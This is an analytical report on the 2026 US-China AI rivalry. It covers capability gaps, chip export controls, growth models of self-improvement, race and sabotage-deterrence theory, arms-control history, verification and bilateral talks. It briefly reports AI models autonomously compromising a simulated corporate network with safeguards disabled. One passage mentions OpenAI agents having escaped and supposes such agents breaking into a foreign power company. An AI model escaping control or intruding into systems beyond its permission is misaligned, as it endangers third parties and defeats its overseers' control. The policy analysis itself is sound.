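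In July the Beijing company Moonshot AI released Kimi K3. The model trailed the two newest American models on Artificial Analysis's overall ranking, but some observers concluded that China had closed the gap with the United States. Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) reports that Kimi K3 beat the best public models from Anthropic and OpenAI in tests of front-end coding, which means building the parts of a website that users see. Flanders-China's *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3 model reduces AI gap with U.S* cites a report by Ryan Fedasiuk of the American Enterprise Institute titled "China has caught up in frontier AI".

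According to ChinaTechNews.com's *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026), Bloomberg Intelligence put the performance gap between US and Chinese AI at a record low of 6% for June, the month before Kimi K3 came out. The gap had averaged 10 to 15% over the previous year. A percentage gap is hard to convert into months or years, because the last few points on a test can take longer to gain than all the others.

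Kimi K3 did much worse at hacking. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), a joint British and American government test, used 41 recent flaws in the Chrome browser's JavaScript engine. The strongest American models could turn about 20 of the flaws into attacks that ran any code the attacker chose, while Kimi K3 could not do this with any of them. How far China trails therefore depends a lot on the skill, and hacking matters more to a rival government than website design. Published scores also leave out the stronger models that the leading American labs have not released.

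A lag measured in months can also mislead because it shrinks when the leaders speed up, even if their rivals get no closer in capability. Epoch AI found that since January 2026, the best open-weight models, which are mostly Chinese, have trailed the best closed ones by only four months on average. But they trailed by eight points on the index, a gain that would have taken American labs about seven months at their earlier pace of 14 points a year. Faster progress by the leaders may therefore explain part of the drop in the lag.

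### Export controls up to November 2026

Since October 2022 the United States has restricted exports to China of advanced AI chips and the equipment for making them, but it has changed course several times. Nvidia designed slower chips that fell just under the limits, and Washington widened the rules to cover them. In April 2025 it restricted one of these chips, the H20, and official Nvidia exports paused. Huawei then overtook Nvidia as the leading source of AI computing power in China, according to Epoch AI. In December 2025 President Trump said he would allow sales of the much stronger H200 in return for a quarter of the revenue. The Council on Foreign Relations calculated that three million H200s would give China more AI computing power than it could produce until at least 2028.

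Chinese companies could also get round the controls without smuggling. They could generally rent restricted chips in other countries, which American rules still allowed in April 2026. They could also use distillation, which means training one model on another's answers. AsiaOne's *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026) describes a Reuters review of more than 300 Chinese papers, patents and other documents, which found increasingly sophisticated ways of distilling American models.

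The Information's *Chinese AI Firms Confront Dire Future as U.S. Tightens Access to Chips* reports that in November 2026 the Commerce Department introduced a new rule and American labs clamped down on the copying of their models. The News International's *US chip curbs and distillation crackdown slow Chinese AI model rollouts* (2026) reports that the rule restricts Chinese companies' access to overseas data centres, and that the two measures together have delayed models such as Z.AI's GLM-5.5. Moonshot usually releases a major model every six months but expects to need 12 months or more if it loses all its overseas computing, according to The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026).

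Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, says the gap could be as long as nine months, which is well within the range of recent years. If it grows well beyond nine months in 2027, Chinese labs were probably relying heavily on rented chips and copied answers. If it stays near seven months, they must have other ways to keep up, such as more efficient training.

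Export controls also have a drawback for the United States, because they give Chinese companies a reason to buy from Huawei even when Nvidia's chips are better. Huawei can then spend the income on improving its own chips, though for now the shortage of memory limits how much it can gain. Meanwhile, Beijing has drafted its own export controls.

### What middle powers can do

A middle power has influence but no leading AI developer, so it has to find something else that the leaders need. One option is to host their data centres. The United Arab Emirates, Saudi Arabia, India, South Korea, Canada and Brazil all have plans for sites of a gigawatt or more. *Europe 2031* counts almost 24 gigawatts of such plans outside Europe, the United States and China, more than the 21 gigawatts it projects for all of Europe by 2031. Some of these sites will probably open late or never.

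A country that hosts a data centre can tax it, cut off its power or seize it. But seizure works only once, because nobody will send replacement chips and the old ones soon become outdated. The United States can also attach conditions to the chips it allows the host to import. Data centres in the Gulf are also within range of Iranian drones.

Countries that control a chokepoint in the chip supply chain have more to bargain with. Two South Korean companies, SK Hynix and Samsung, make most of the world's high-bandwidth memory. The Netherlands has ASML, whose extreme ultraviolet lithography machines print the finest patterns on chips. At American urging, the Dutch government has never let ASML sell these machines to China, which is a large part of why Chinese factories can't match Taiwan's.

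These countries would find it much harder to use their chokepoints against the United States. ASML's machines contain American parts, so Washington could retaliate against the company, and South Korea and Taiwan rely on American military protection. A slower delivery or a delayed repair is a more believable threat than an embargo. That threat could be enough to win a promise that Washington will not cut off an ally's hospitals without notice, as it effectively did in June 2026.

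Countries that pool their money may still have too little computing power to compete at the frontier. The European Union plans up to five "AI gigafactories" with about 100,000 advanced chips each. If each chip were worth three H100s, five sites would have 1.5 million H100-equivalents in total, or about 6.5% of what Nvidia will ship in 2026 alone. That would be enough to run models for a great many European users and train some useful ones, but not to keep up with the leaders.

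Segal notes that middle powers also hope that using AI widely will matter as much as inventing it. He doubts they could ever catch up if AI systems begin to improve themselves rapidly.

### Does a lead grow or fade?

A simple equation shows what Segal's worry depends on. Let *A* be a state's AI capability, and suppose that it grows at the rate

d*A*/d*t* = *kA*^*p*

where *k* sets the overall speed. The exponent *p* is the strength of recursive self-improvement, or how much existing AI speeds up the creation of better AI. If *p* is 0, existing AI does not help at all. The percentage growth rate is *k* × *A*^(*p* − 1), so the state with more capability grows faster in percentage terms only if *p* is above 1.

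Suppose one state starts at 2 and another at 1, with *k* = 1 for both.

| Strength of self-improvement | Time | Leader | Follower | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *p* = 0.5 | 10 | 41.1 | 36 | 1.14 |
| *p* = 1 | 10 | About 44,000 | About 22,000 | 2 |
| *p* = 1.5 | 1.2 | 87 | 6.25 | About 14 |

For any *p* other than 1, the solution is *A*(*t*) = [*A*₀^(1 − *p*) + (1 − *p*)*kt*]^(1/(1 − *p*)), where *A*₀ is the starting value. With *p* = 1.5 and *t* = 1.2, the expression in square brackets is 2^(−0.5) − 0.6, or about 0.107, for the leader and 1 − 0.6, or 0.4, for the follower. Raising these to the power of −2 gives about 87 for the leader and 6.25 for the follower.

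With *p* = 1.5, the leader's capability would become infinite at about *t* = 1.41. This is impossible because chips, electricity or something else would run short first, and *p* would fall. For this reason, Clancy and Naugle expect national AI capability to follow an S-shaped curve, growing fast and then leveling off as a country reaches the limits of its resources.

In this model, a gap in months is a poor guide to power because the follower repeats the leader's path after a fixed delay, whatever the value of *p*. With *p* = 1.5, the follower needs about 0.59 units of time to get from 1 to 2, and it stays that far behind while the ratio between the two climbs from 2 to 14. A steady seven-month gap between American and Chinese models could therefore accompany a lead in power that is fading, holding or becoming overwhelming.

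Copying and theft lower the ratio. Suppose the follower also gains, per unit of time, an amount equal to the difference between the two states. With *p* = 1, the ratio then falls from 2 to about 1.2 by *t* = 1.2 and keeps falling towards 1. With *p* = 1.5, it first falls to about 1.6, but returns to about 2 by *t* = 1.2 and then rises without limit, so copying only delays the leader's growing advantage. A gap that narrows today could therefore still widen later if self-improvement is strong and the follower does not get better at copying.

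### Outgrowing the rest of the world

Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025) applies the same kind of equation, with *p* = 2, to whole economies. Once AI and robots can do nearly all work, a country can spend its output on building more of them, which then produce more output. A country that started far enough ahead might end up with more than 99% of world output without attacking anyone. Forethought calls the idea speculative and acknowledges that most economists do not expect AI to speed up growth that much.

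Trade weakens the argument, because countries that trade with one another grow as a bloc. The United States has about 25% of world output, so the countries that produce the other 75% could trade among themselves and outgrow it. To outgrow the rest of the world, a country or alliance would need more than half of world output. The United States and its allies together already have that much. Forethought thinks AI could take the United States past half on its own, since Britain's share of world output rose eightfold during the Industrial Revolution.

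No country can make everything it needs, so cutting off trade would be expensive. Forethought describes a scenario in which every country's output temporarily falls to a third of its previous level. A country whose economy doubled every year would recover quickly, and it could threaten to cut off trade to get better terms.

Forethought finds the objection about copying much more convincing. Suppose American AI systems show German workers how to build advanced robots in German factories. American companies would compete for that business, but the robots, and the ability to make more, would be in Germany. To prevent this, the US government would have to forbid sales that American companies badly want to make. Forethought tentatively concludes that the leader could outgrow the rest of the world only with a determined and well-coordinated effort to keep its technology from spreading. It thinks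 the most likely version is an American-led alliance that extends today's chip controls to outgrow authoritarian states.

*Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024), by the political scientist Jeffrey Ding, compares three industrial revolutions and finds that the winners were the countries that spread a general-purpose technology most widely through their economies. Ding doubts that inventing a technology first makes a country powerful. In the late nineteenth century, Germany led the world in chemicals, but the United States overtook Britain because it had trained many more engineers who could apply new machine tools across different industries. In the 1980s, Japan dominated consumer electronics and memory chips, but American businesses adopted computers more widely and the United States stayed ahead.

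In the growth equation, poor adoption means a low *k*. If *p* = 1, a state that starts at 1 with a *k* of 1 overtakes a state that starts at 2 with a *k* of 0.8 at about *t* = 3.5.

The United States is well ahead of China in AI revenue, one measure of adoption. Epoch AI estimates that China's six leading AI companies earn about a tenth of the combined AI revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic. But revenue understates how much AI Chinese businesses use, because Chinese models are cheaper and businesses can run the open-weight ones without paying the developer.

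Ding's history is a good reason to doubt any forecast that a country will dominate the world just because it has the best AI model. That reason is weaker if AI becomes able to do most jobs. In all his cases, people had to learn how to use the new technology, which took decades and favoured countries with good technical education. AI that could train workers or replace them would shorten that delay. Adoption would then depend less on engineers and more on chips and electricity, and a government can block another country's access to the most advanced chips more easily than its access to education.

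### What late 2026 suggests about self-improvement

Progress has sped up at least once. According to Epoch AI, the best score on the Capabilities Index began rising almost twice as fast in April 2024, and from September 2024 it rose at a nearly constant 14 points a year. In November 2026, Claude Fable 5.2 reached 174, according to that month's issue of *The Epoch Brief*. That was about 20 points above Gemini 3 Pro, which had led a year earlier with 154.

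In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (November 2026), METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, reported a sharper change. Using OpenAI's own records, it found that the error of the company's base models in predicting unseen text has fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than it did from 2022 through 2025, although standard scaling laws would suggest a slowdown.

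A *p* above 1 would produce faster progress, but faster progress has other possible causes. The labs have been buying far more computing power each year, which would speed up progress even if AI did none of the research. A new method can also cause a single jump, as models that reason step by step probably did in 2024. The index also has no natural unit, so a straight line means exponential growth and *p* = 1 if each point multiplies capability by a fixed factor, but *p* = 0 if each point adds a fixed amount.

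Chip supply may also hold back a country whose AI is improving its own software. Epoch AI estimates that new computing capacity doubles every nine months. OpenAI and Anthropic have grown faster than that by taking a larger share of the total. Epoch AI expects this to become harder within a few years as they use up what is available. After that, their growth would depend on new factories, which take years to build.

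Evidence from late 2026 makes it plausible that *p* is above 1 for AI software, at least for a time. It doesn't show the same for a whole country's capability, which also depends on chips, power stations and people who use the results. A better test would compare successive models trained with equal computing power. If their progress kept accelerating as AI took over more of the research, the acceleration would be hard to explain without self-improvement.

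### From a lead to force

A state with a better model gains a decisive strategic advantage, meaning the power to overcome every rival, only if it can turn the model into something that a rival can't counter in time. Clancy and Naugle compare generations of AI to generations of combat aircraft, since a few of the newest fighters can beat a larger fleet of old ones. But fighters also need pilots, bases, spare parts and an air force that has practised with them.

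Hacking needs the least of this. In December 2026 the UK AI Security Institute published *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy, our hardest cyber range to date*. Both of these OpenAI models took over the institute's hardest simulated company network, without human help, in every run they completed. An earlier OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, had never succeeded. The network was hardened, nobody had planted a way in, and both models did original security research to find one. At GPT-6.2 Astra's median cost of $168, 100,000 attempts would cost about $17 million.

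In April, Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to beat UK AISI's small, weakly defended network. UK AISI and CAISI found that the Chinese model Kimi K3 beat the same network in July, in one of ten attempts. It completed an average of 17 of the 32 steps, compared with 28.5 for the best American models. A Chinese model thus matched the American breakthrough within about three months, though far less reliably, and by December American models were solving a much harder problem.

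The December tests were easier than a real attack in important ways. The institute had switched off the models' safeguards, a setup error gave them extra access at the start, and nobody was defending the network. An army can watch for intruders, keep its most important systems offline and restore others from backups. Even a successful attack would help only if the attacker had forces ready to exploit the confusion before the victim recovered. Still, a state that is months behind could face a dangerous period in which its rival's models can find flaws in its networks that its own models can't.

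Nuclear weapons are the main reason that even a very large lead in AI might not be decisive. A state that would lose a war can still deter one if enough of its nuclear weapons would survive an attack. Suppose it has ten missile submarines at sea, and an attacker has a 95% chance of finding and sinking each one. If those chances are independent, the attacker has only about a 60% chance of sinking all ten. Even at 99% for each submarine, there is roughly a 10% chance that at least one survives, and a single submarine can destroy many cities. The attacker could not rehearse the whole operation, and its leaders would have to trust an AI system's estimate of the odds.

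AI could make the chances of disabling each submarine less independent. A new kind of sensor might reveal every submarine at once, or an intruder in the command system might stop all of them from receiving the order to fire. In that case, a 95% chance of disabling one submarine would also be a 95% chance of disabling the whole fleet. Governments keep the details of these systems secret, so outsiders can't tell how likely this is. The state with the weaker AI can't be sure either, so it might build more missiles or put them on higher alert.

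Nuclear deterrence also protects only nine states and the allies they are willing to defend, and it works badly against the peaceful route that Forethought describes. A government could hardly make a credible threat of nuclear war just to stop a rival's economy from doubling every year. After ten doublings, that economy would be about a thousand times larger, and the rival might be able to afford defences that made the threat useless. A state that expected this would want to slow its rival, by sabotage or agreement, while its own nuclear weapons could still deter.

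## Whether rival states can avoid a dangerous race

A state that fears falling behind can try to slow its rival, or it can try to go faster itself, for example by spending less time on safety. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models how far competitors would cut their precautions to finish first. The model describes development teams, but governments that direct or hurry their labs face the same trade-off.

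### Why a close race is a careless one

Suppose two teams are competing to build the first very powerful AI. Each chooses a level of safety from 0 to 1, which is also the chance that its AI will work without causing a disaster. Precautions take time, so a team's score is its capability minus its safety, and the higher score wins. A team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0, no matter who causes it. It values its rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* is its enmity toward that rival. A team with an enmity of 0 doesn't mind who wins, while one with an enmity of 1 thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

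The leader's capability exceeds the laggard's by *D*, and both teams know it. If the leader chooses safety *s*, the laggard can win only by choosing less than *s* − *D*, so winning is worth just under *s* − *D* to it. Staying behind is worth *s*(1 − *e*), because the leader succeeds with probability *s* and the laggard values that success at 1 − *e*. The laggard has no reason to race as long as

*s* − *D* ≤ *s*(1 − *e*)

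Subtracting *s* from both sides gives *se* ≤ *D*, or *s* ≤ *D*/*e*. The leader can therefore choose a safety level of at most *D*/*e*, or 1 if *D*/*e* is larger than 1.

With a lead of 0.2 and an enmity of 0.4, the leader can choose a safety level of up to 0.5 without giving the laggard a reason to race. If the leader chose 0.8, the laggard could win with a safety level just under 0.6. Winning would be worth almost 0.6 to the laggard and staying behind only 0.8 × 0.6 = 0.48, so it would race. If the leader chose 0.5, the laggard would have to cut its safety to 0.3 to draw level, and staying behind is already worth 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.3. With the same lead but an enmity of 1, the limit falls to 0.2, which means an 80% chance of disaster.

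Armstrong and colleagues give the same formula for any number of teams that know one another's capabilities, with *D* as the gap between the top two. This formula describes a best case, because a laggard that expects to lose gains nothing from being careful. It might cut its safety further than it needs to, and the leader would then have to cut its own to stay ahead.

Knowing more about a rival makes the race more dangerous in this model. Suppose two bitter rivals, with an enmity of 1, each draw a capability at random between 0 and 1. If neither knows any capabilities, even its own, the chance of disaster is 50%. If both know everything, the chance is about 67%, because a leader that sees a rival just behind sharply cuts its safety precautions. With five bitter rivals and full knowledge, it is 83%. Halving the enmity between two rivals lowers the chance to about 42% with full knowledge and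 to zero with none.

A policy that lengthens a country's lead can still make the race more dangerous if it also makes the rival more hostile. If export controls on chips raised the American lead from 0.2 to 0.3 but doubled the enmity from 0.4 to 0.8, the leader's safety limit would fall from 0.5 to 0.375. The example shows that supporters of chip controls need to consider how Beijing reacts as well as how many months the controls gain. It doesn't show that the controls have backfired, because nobody can measure these quantities for real countries.

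The model leaves out unequal enmities, uncertainty about safety, and how a race unfolds over time, all of which Armstrong and colleagues mention a fuller version could include. Its teams also can't steal from or sabotage each other, or decide to build nothing. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) points out that the model assumes a disaster harms all teams equally. A government that expected to survive a disaster better than its rivals would take more risks than the formula suggests.

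The model's most serious omission may be disagreement about the danger, since it assumes that both teams know exactly how much risk a shortcut adds. A real official who thinks the risk is tiny will see little reason to avoid the shortcut, whatever their goodwill towards the rival. Shared evidence about accidents could help, even though shared knowledge of capabilities makes the race worse.

### Deterrence by sabotage

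Unlike the teams in the model, states can attack a rival's project before it finishes. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang (2025) argue that the threat of such attacks could keep the peace. Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, Schmidt used to run Google, and Wang headed the AI data company Scale AI at the time. They call this form of deterrence Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after the Cold War's mutual assured destruction.

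MAIM rests on the idea that a state would rather stop a rival's bid for superintelligence than wait. If the bid succeeds, the rival may be able to dominate everyone else, and if its developers lose control, the disaster may spread to everyone else. Each state knows the other would want to stop it, so neither should expect to complete such a bid undisturbed. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang think the major powers are already close to this situation because data centres are easy to damage.

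A state that wants to stop a rival's AI project can start with spying and move to covert hacking, perhaps corrupting a training run to make the model worse. After that it could openly attack power stations or cooling systems, and finally bomb the data centre. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang suggest that governments tell one another about these steps in advance and build data centres far from cities, so that an attack would kill fewer people.

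Under nuclear deterrence, a state can wait until an enemy has attacked and then retaliate with the weapons that survive. MAIM instead requires a state to sabotage a rival's project before it is finished, when it has not yet harmed anyone. If the state waits too long, the finished model may be able to block the sabotage, or the rival may already have copied the weights to other sites. A frightened government therefore has a reason to strike early, on poor evidence.

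That makes detection the first big problem. Suppose there is a 5% chance in a given year that a rival is making a secret bid for dominance, and that intelligence agencies would detect a real bid 80% of the time but mistake ordinary research for one 10% of the time. Only about 30% of alarms would be correct, so a state that attacked after every alarm would mostly attack ordinary research.

Supporters of MAIM can reply that frontier projects are hard to hide and the labs are poorly protected against spies. But the tighter security that Aschenbrenner wants would weaken this reply. If American labs shut out Chinese intelligence completely, Beijing could no longer see that a project was harmless, and it might assume the project was dangerous.

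Red lines are a harder problem because AI improves gradually. States have no agreed test for a bid for dominance, whereas anyone can tell whether a nuclear weapon has exploded. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang pay most attention to recursive self-improvement without human help. Labs already hand over more of their research to AI every year, so a government could approach this line in small steps, none of them serious enough for its rival to start a war over.

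Nuclear powers also keep their thresholds vague, which can make a cautious opponent stay well short of them. This works better for nuclear weapons than for AI, because the opponent gives up little in peacetime by being cautious. An AI lab that stays well short of an unclear threshold gives up profitable research, so companies will press their government to find out where the threshold is.

The remaining objection is that sabotage could start a war. Past cases suggest that covert sabotage can avoid war but may not stop a programme. Stuxnet, a computer worm that experts widely attribute to the United States and Israel, destroyed about a thousand Iranian centrifuges around 2009 without causing a war. Iran replaced them and went on enriching uranium. Israel bombed Iraq's Osirak reactor in 1981, and the political scientist Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer argues in *Revisiting Osirak* (2011) that Iraq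 responded with a secret and more determined weapons programme. If an attack led a state to hide its AI project, the project would be harder to monitor and probably run less carefully.

MAIM is also hardest for the weaker side to carry out. China would have to be able to disrupt an American project, but in 2026 its best public model was far worse at hacking than American ones. If covert sabotage failed, China's other choice would be to bomb data centres in a country with thousands of nuclear warheads. American and Chinese leaders might each doubt that the other side would bomb their data centres.

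Hendrycks and Adam Khoja answered critics in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (2025). Their case depends on deterrence being better than the alternatives. States will think about sabotage whether or not anyone approves of it, so it makes sense to plan how to limit the damage. But the threat of sabotage depends too much on guesswork to keep the peace by itself. Its main use may be to make both governments want an agreement under which they no longer have to guess.

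### When the reasons for racing are reasons to stop

Corin Katzke and Gideon Futerman argue in *The Manhattan Trap* (2025) that a race to superintelligence defeats its own purpose. They accept the main premises of people who want the United States to race, which are that superintelligence would give its owner a decisive military advantage and that governments understand this and act rationally. From these premises they derive three dangers.

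If superintelligence would give the first state to build it a decisive advantage, a rival that was losing the race would have a strong reason to start a war before the race ended. Fast development would also leave less time to make sure that people could control the system, and an uncontrolled system powerful enough to defeat an army would be very dangerous. Even if a state won without a war and kept control of its system, whoever directed the project would gain enormous power, which could end democracy in that country. Each of these dangers grows with the power of superintelligence, so advocates of racing can't strengthen their case by describing a more powerful AI.

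Katzke and Futerman conclude that states face a trust dilemma, in which each prefers to hold back if it believes the other will too. Many people instead describe the AI race as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by racing, no matter what the other does. The made-up numbers below show what one state gets in a trust dilemma.

| | Rival holds back | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| **State holds back** | 4 | 0 |
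| **State races** | 3 | 1 |

Let *q* be the chance that the rival holds back. Holding back is worth 4*q*, and racing is worth 3*q* + (1 − *q*), so the state should hold back if *q* is at least 50%. If racing alone were worth 5 instead of 3, the table would describe a prisoner's dilemma, and the state would race however much it trusted its rival. Aschenbrenner disagrees with Katzke and Futerman largely about how much racing alone is worth. Aschenbrenner thinks a country that is well ahead can use part of its lead to slow down and make its AI safe, which would make racing alone attractive.

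Fear of losing also matters. If holding back while the rival raced were worth −2 instead of 0, the state would need to be 75% confident that its rival would hold back too. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) models an extreme case, in which the winner gains a large advantage and a disaster would hurt everyone. It finds conditions in which the players race however large the disaster would be. Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026) are more hopeful, arguing in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* that self-interest could lead countries to a moratorium on superintelligence. Both conclusions are consistent with the table, because they depend on how much a government fears disaster compared with coming second.

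*Against racing to AGI* (2025), which makes an argument close to Katzke and Futerman's, defines a racing government as one whose main aim in frontier AI policy is to get AGI before anyone else. Such a government avoids rules that slow its own labs and tries to slow its rivals' labs. By that definition, a country can stay ahead and protect its secrets without racing if it is willing to accept some delay for safety.

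The trap gives both sides a strong reason to negotiate if they accept its premises. A president who thinks superintelligence is many years away, or expects it to be easy to control, can rationally reject the argument. Even a leader who accepts every premise needs a way to know that the other side has stopped racing.

### The Baruch Plan

The United States and the Soviet Union faced that problem in 1946. In June, the financier Bernard Baruch presented an American plan for atomic energy to a new United Nations commission. Under the plan, an international Atomic Development Authority would own or manage all atomic work that could threaten world security, from uranium mines to processing plants. It would license and inspect all other atomic work. Once the system was working, the United States would stop making bombs, dispose of those it had and hand over what it knew about producing atomic energy.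 No country could use its Security Council veto to escape punishment for a violation.

Baruch was offering to give up a monopoly, which no AI leader has offered to do. But the order of the steps made the offer unattractive to Moscow. The Soviet Union would have had to open its territory to inspectors and accept limits on its own atomic work while the United States still had bombs. It would also have had to give up its veto in a United Nations where American allies held most of the votes. Days later, the Soviet diplomat Andrei Gromyko proposed the opposite order, in which countries would first ban atomic weapons and destroy existing ones within three months, then work out controls. Washington was unwilling to disarm before it could check that Moscow wasn't building a bomb.

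The commission approved the American plan on 31 December 1946 by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining. The plan was never adopted, because the Soviet Union could veto it in the Security Council. Stalin had ordered a crash programme to build a bomb in August 1945, and Soviet spies had obtained details of the American design. The Soviet Union tested its first bomb in August 1949. Historians disagree about whether any offer could have changed Stalin's mind, so the failure is only moderate evidence that better terms would have worked.

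An AI agreement would have one advantage over the Baruch Plan, because the United States and China both have advanced AI projects and could take matching steps at the same time, such as each opening one large data centre to inspectors. A freeze on training would still favour whichever country was ahead. China would be promising not to catch up, so it would probably ask for access to the leading models, an end to some chip controls, or something similar in return.

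Rival states later reached smaller agreements, mostly on things each side could check. In 1963, the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain banned nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, where distant instruments could detect them. They left out underground tests, which were harder to tell from earthquakes. The United States had wanted at least seven inspections a year, and the Soviet Union would accept no more than three.

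Satellites let the two superpowers count each other's long-range missile launchers, which made it possible to freeze those numbers in 1972. Both also promised not to interfere with the other's satellites. But they didn't limit the number of warheads on each missile, and both then fitted missiles with several. A limit on AI training compute could go wrong in a similar way, because better algorithms can produce more capable models with the same compute.

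The last step was to allow inspectors on the ground. Under a 1987 treaty, the United States and the Soviet Union destroyed 2,692 shorter-range and intermediate-range missiles while each other's inspectors watched. The world's stock of nuclear warheads has fallen from about 70,000 in 1986 to about 12,000. Some of that progress has since been lost. The United States left the 1987 treaty in 2019, and the last treaty limiting American and Russian long-range nuclear weapons expired in February 2026.

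The nuclear agreements took decades and never created the authority that Baruch wanted. But they showed that governments that deeply distrust each other can keep useful limits for years if they can see most of what matters. The two sides also had time, since both could survive a long arms race as long as neither fired. If AI progress keeps accelerating, Washington and Beijing may have to agree before either has a reliable way to check that the other is complying.

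### What inspectors could check

Verification means checking whether another party is keeping an agreement. For AI, it would have to begin with compute, because large clusters are hard to hide. A site with 100,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips needs roughly 140 megawatts of power. Confirming what the chips are being used for is much harder than finding the site.

| What an inspector wants to know | How well could an inspector find out? |
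|---|---|
| Where the largest data centres are | Well, from satellite images and electricity use |
| How many chips a declared site holds | Well, if the owner allows visits |
| How many chips a country holds in all | Roughly, from factory and customs records that miss smuggled chips |
| Whether a declared training run was as described | Possibly, with chip logs and partial repeats of the run |
| Whether chips are serving customers or doing secret research | Poorly, without detailed access to the work |
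| Whether a lab has found a better algorithm | Hardly at all |
| Whether someone has a hidden copy of a model | Hardly at all |

*What Does It Take to Catch a Chinchilla?* (Yonadav Shavit, 2023) proposes a way to check training runs. Each chip would occasionally record a digital fingerprint of the model weights in its memory, and the developer would keep a detailed record of every large run. Inspectors would later collect fingerprints from a random sample of chips, and the developer would have to show that each came from a declared run. To catch a false record, inspectors could repeat short stretches of the training and compare the results. Because a fingerprint does not reveal the weights, a lab could prove a good deal about its training without giving away its model.

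Inspectors could examine a random sample of chips instead of every one. If 1% of the chips at a site were doing forbidden work, a random sample of 300 would include at least one of them about 95% of the time. The same sample size works no matter how large the site is, as long as the logs on those chips are accurate and inspectors can choose freely from all the chips at the site.

Inspectors can sample only the chips they know exist. Epoch AI's lowest and highest estimates of smuggled computing power in China at the end of 2025 differ by 1.3 million H100-equivalents, enough for 13 hidden sites of 100,000 chips each. An agreement that began now would therefore start with large uncertainty about how much computing power each side already had. New chips would be easier to track because so few factories make them, so the uncertainty would shrink over several years as old chips wore out or became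 obsolete.

Each government would also have to trust the equipment that does the checking. Most of the best chips are American designs, and in July 2025 China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia over alleged back doors in the H20 chip, which the company denied having. Beijing is unlikely to accept fingerprints from hardware it thinks Washington can control. Engineers from both countries could jointly build monitoring devices that are separate from the chips, or each side could inspect the other's devices, but either approach would take time, and no rival governments have yet tried one on frontier AI.

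Checking compute also doesn't reveal whether an AI system is safe. An inspector could confirm that a lab trained a system with an agreed number of operations and still not know whether it would deceive its users or help someone build a weapon. Governments could test the system as well, but the test would show a rival what it can do. In Armstrong and colleagues' model of an AI race, knowing a rival's capabilities makes the race more dangerous. The safest inspection would therefore report only whether each side had kept to the limit, and inspectors would have to detect violations without disclosing what else they learned.

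Agreements without verification can set a standard, but they offer little protection against a government that cheats. The Biological Weapons Convention, signed in 1972, has no inspectors. The Soviet Union joined it and then ran an enormous secret weapons programme for nearly two decades.

### What Washington and Beijing agreed in 2026

American and Chinese leaders discussed AI at three meetings between May and November 2026. So far they have agreed to talk and to warn each other, but they have not agreed to any limits. In May, The Next Web's *Trump leaves Beijing saying he and Xi talked AI guardrails* reported that the two sides had signed nothing. When journalists asked Trump what guardrails he meant, he called them "standard guardrails that we talk about all the time".

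The September talks produced more, including an American proposal for an alert system for AI incidents that threatened national security. China's commerce ministry said the two governments had held their first dialogue on AI during trade talks just before Xi's state visit to Washington, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). Treating AI as part of trade policy means a quarrel over tariffs could interrupt discussions of safety.

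As the US-China summit ended, Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026) of the Institute for Security and Technology noted in *Before the first AI crisis* that it had produced no formal AI agreement. They argued that the two countries needed to get used to talking before they faced an emergency. Hours later, the White House announced in *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026) that the countries had set up a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" on risks and benefits, with another exchange due by November, and would create a communication channel for incidents.

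"Super intelligence" here is simply President Trump's preferred name for AI. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, reports that the White House said both sides had agreed to use the term. But the Chinese government's English text, which *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) compares with the American one, calls the talks the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue". The two texts otherwise match closely, and Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree to establish AI dialogue* (2026) confirms both the dialogue and the channel. The September announcement is the most solid result of the year because both governments publicly committed themselves to it.

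Neither government has said publicly what counts as an incident. Stan (2026), in *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*, notes that the American fact sheet does not define the term, and Berkowitz adds that it is unclear what each side would tell the other. The definition matters because it could determine how soon one government calls the other. Suppose an American lab's agents escaped, as OpenAI's did earlier in the year, and broke into a Chinese power company. A quick call could persuade Beijing that the break-in was an accident, not an attack. But if "incident" meant only an event that had already caused serious damage, the call might come after China had begun to retaliate.

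The channel would also need both governments to be willing to answer it. In February 2023, after an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon, the US defence secretary asked to speak to his Chinese counterpart, but China declined the call. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reports that the two governments also agreed to speed up work on military crisis communications, which might help. The report says analysts saw no major breakthrough at the summit but thought the working groups created there could stop disputes from escalating.

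Trump and Xi met for about an hour in Shenzhen on 19 November. Trump told NBC afterwards that they thought it good to have "at least minimum guardrails" for AI but had not defined them, according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI* (2026). Such guardrails could be anything from a promise to keep talking to a ban on AI control of nuclear weapons. Until the governments define them, the agreement has no specific terms that anyone could break or check.

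Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent gave a more specific account the next day. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) quotes him as saying both that people should always be involved in "any military decisions" that AI makes and that no "major military operation" should begin without a human. The first version would cover a drone that picks its own target, while the second might cover only the decision to start a campaign. Either would go further than the November 2024 agreement between President Biden and Xi that humans should keep control over decisions to use nuclear weapons.

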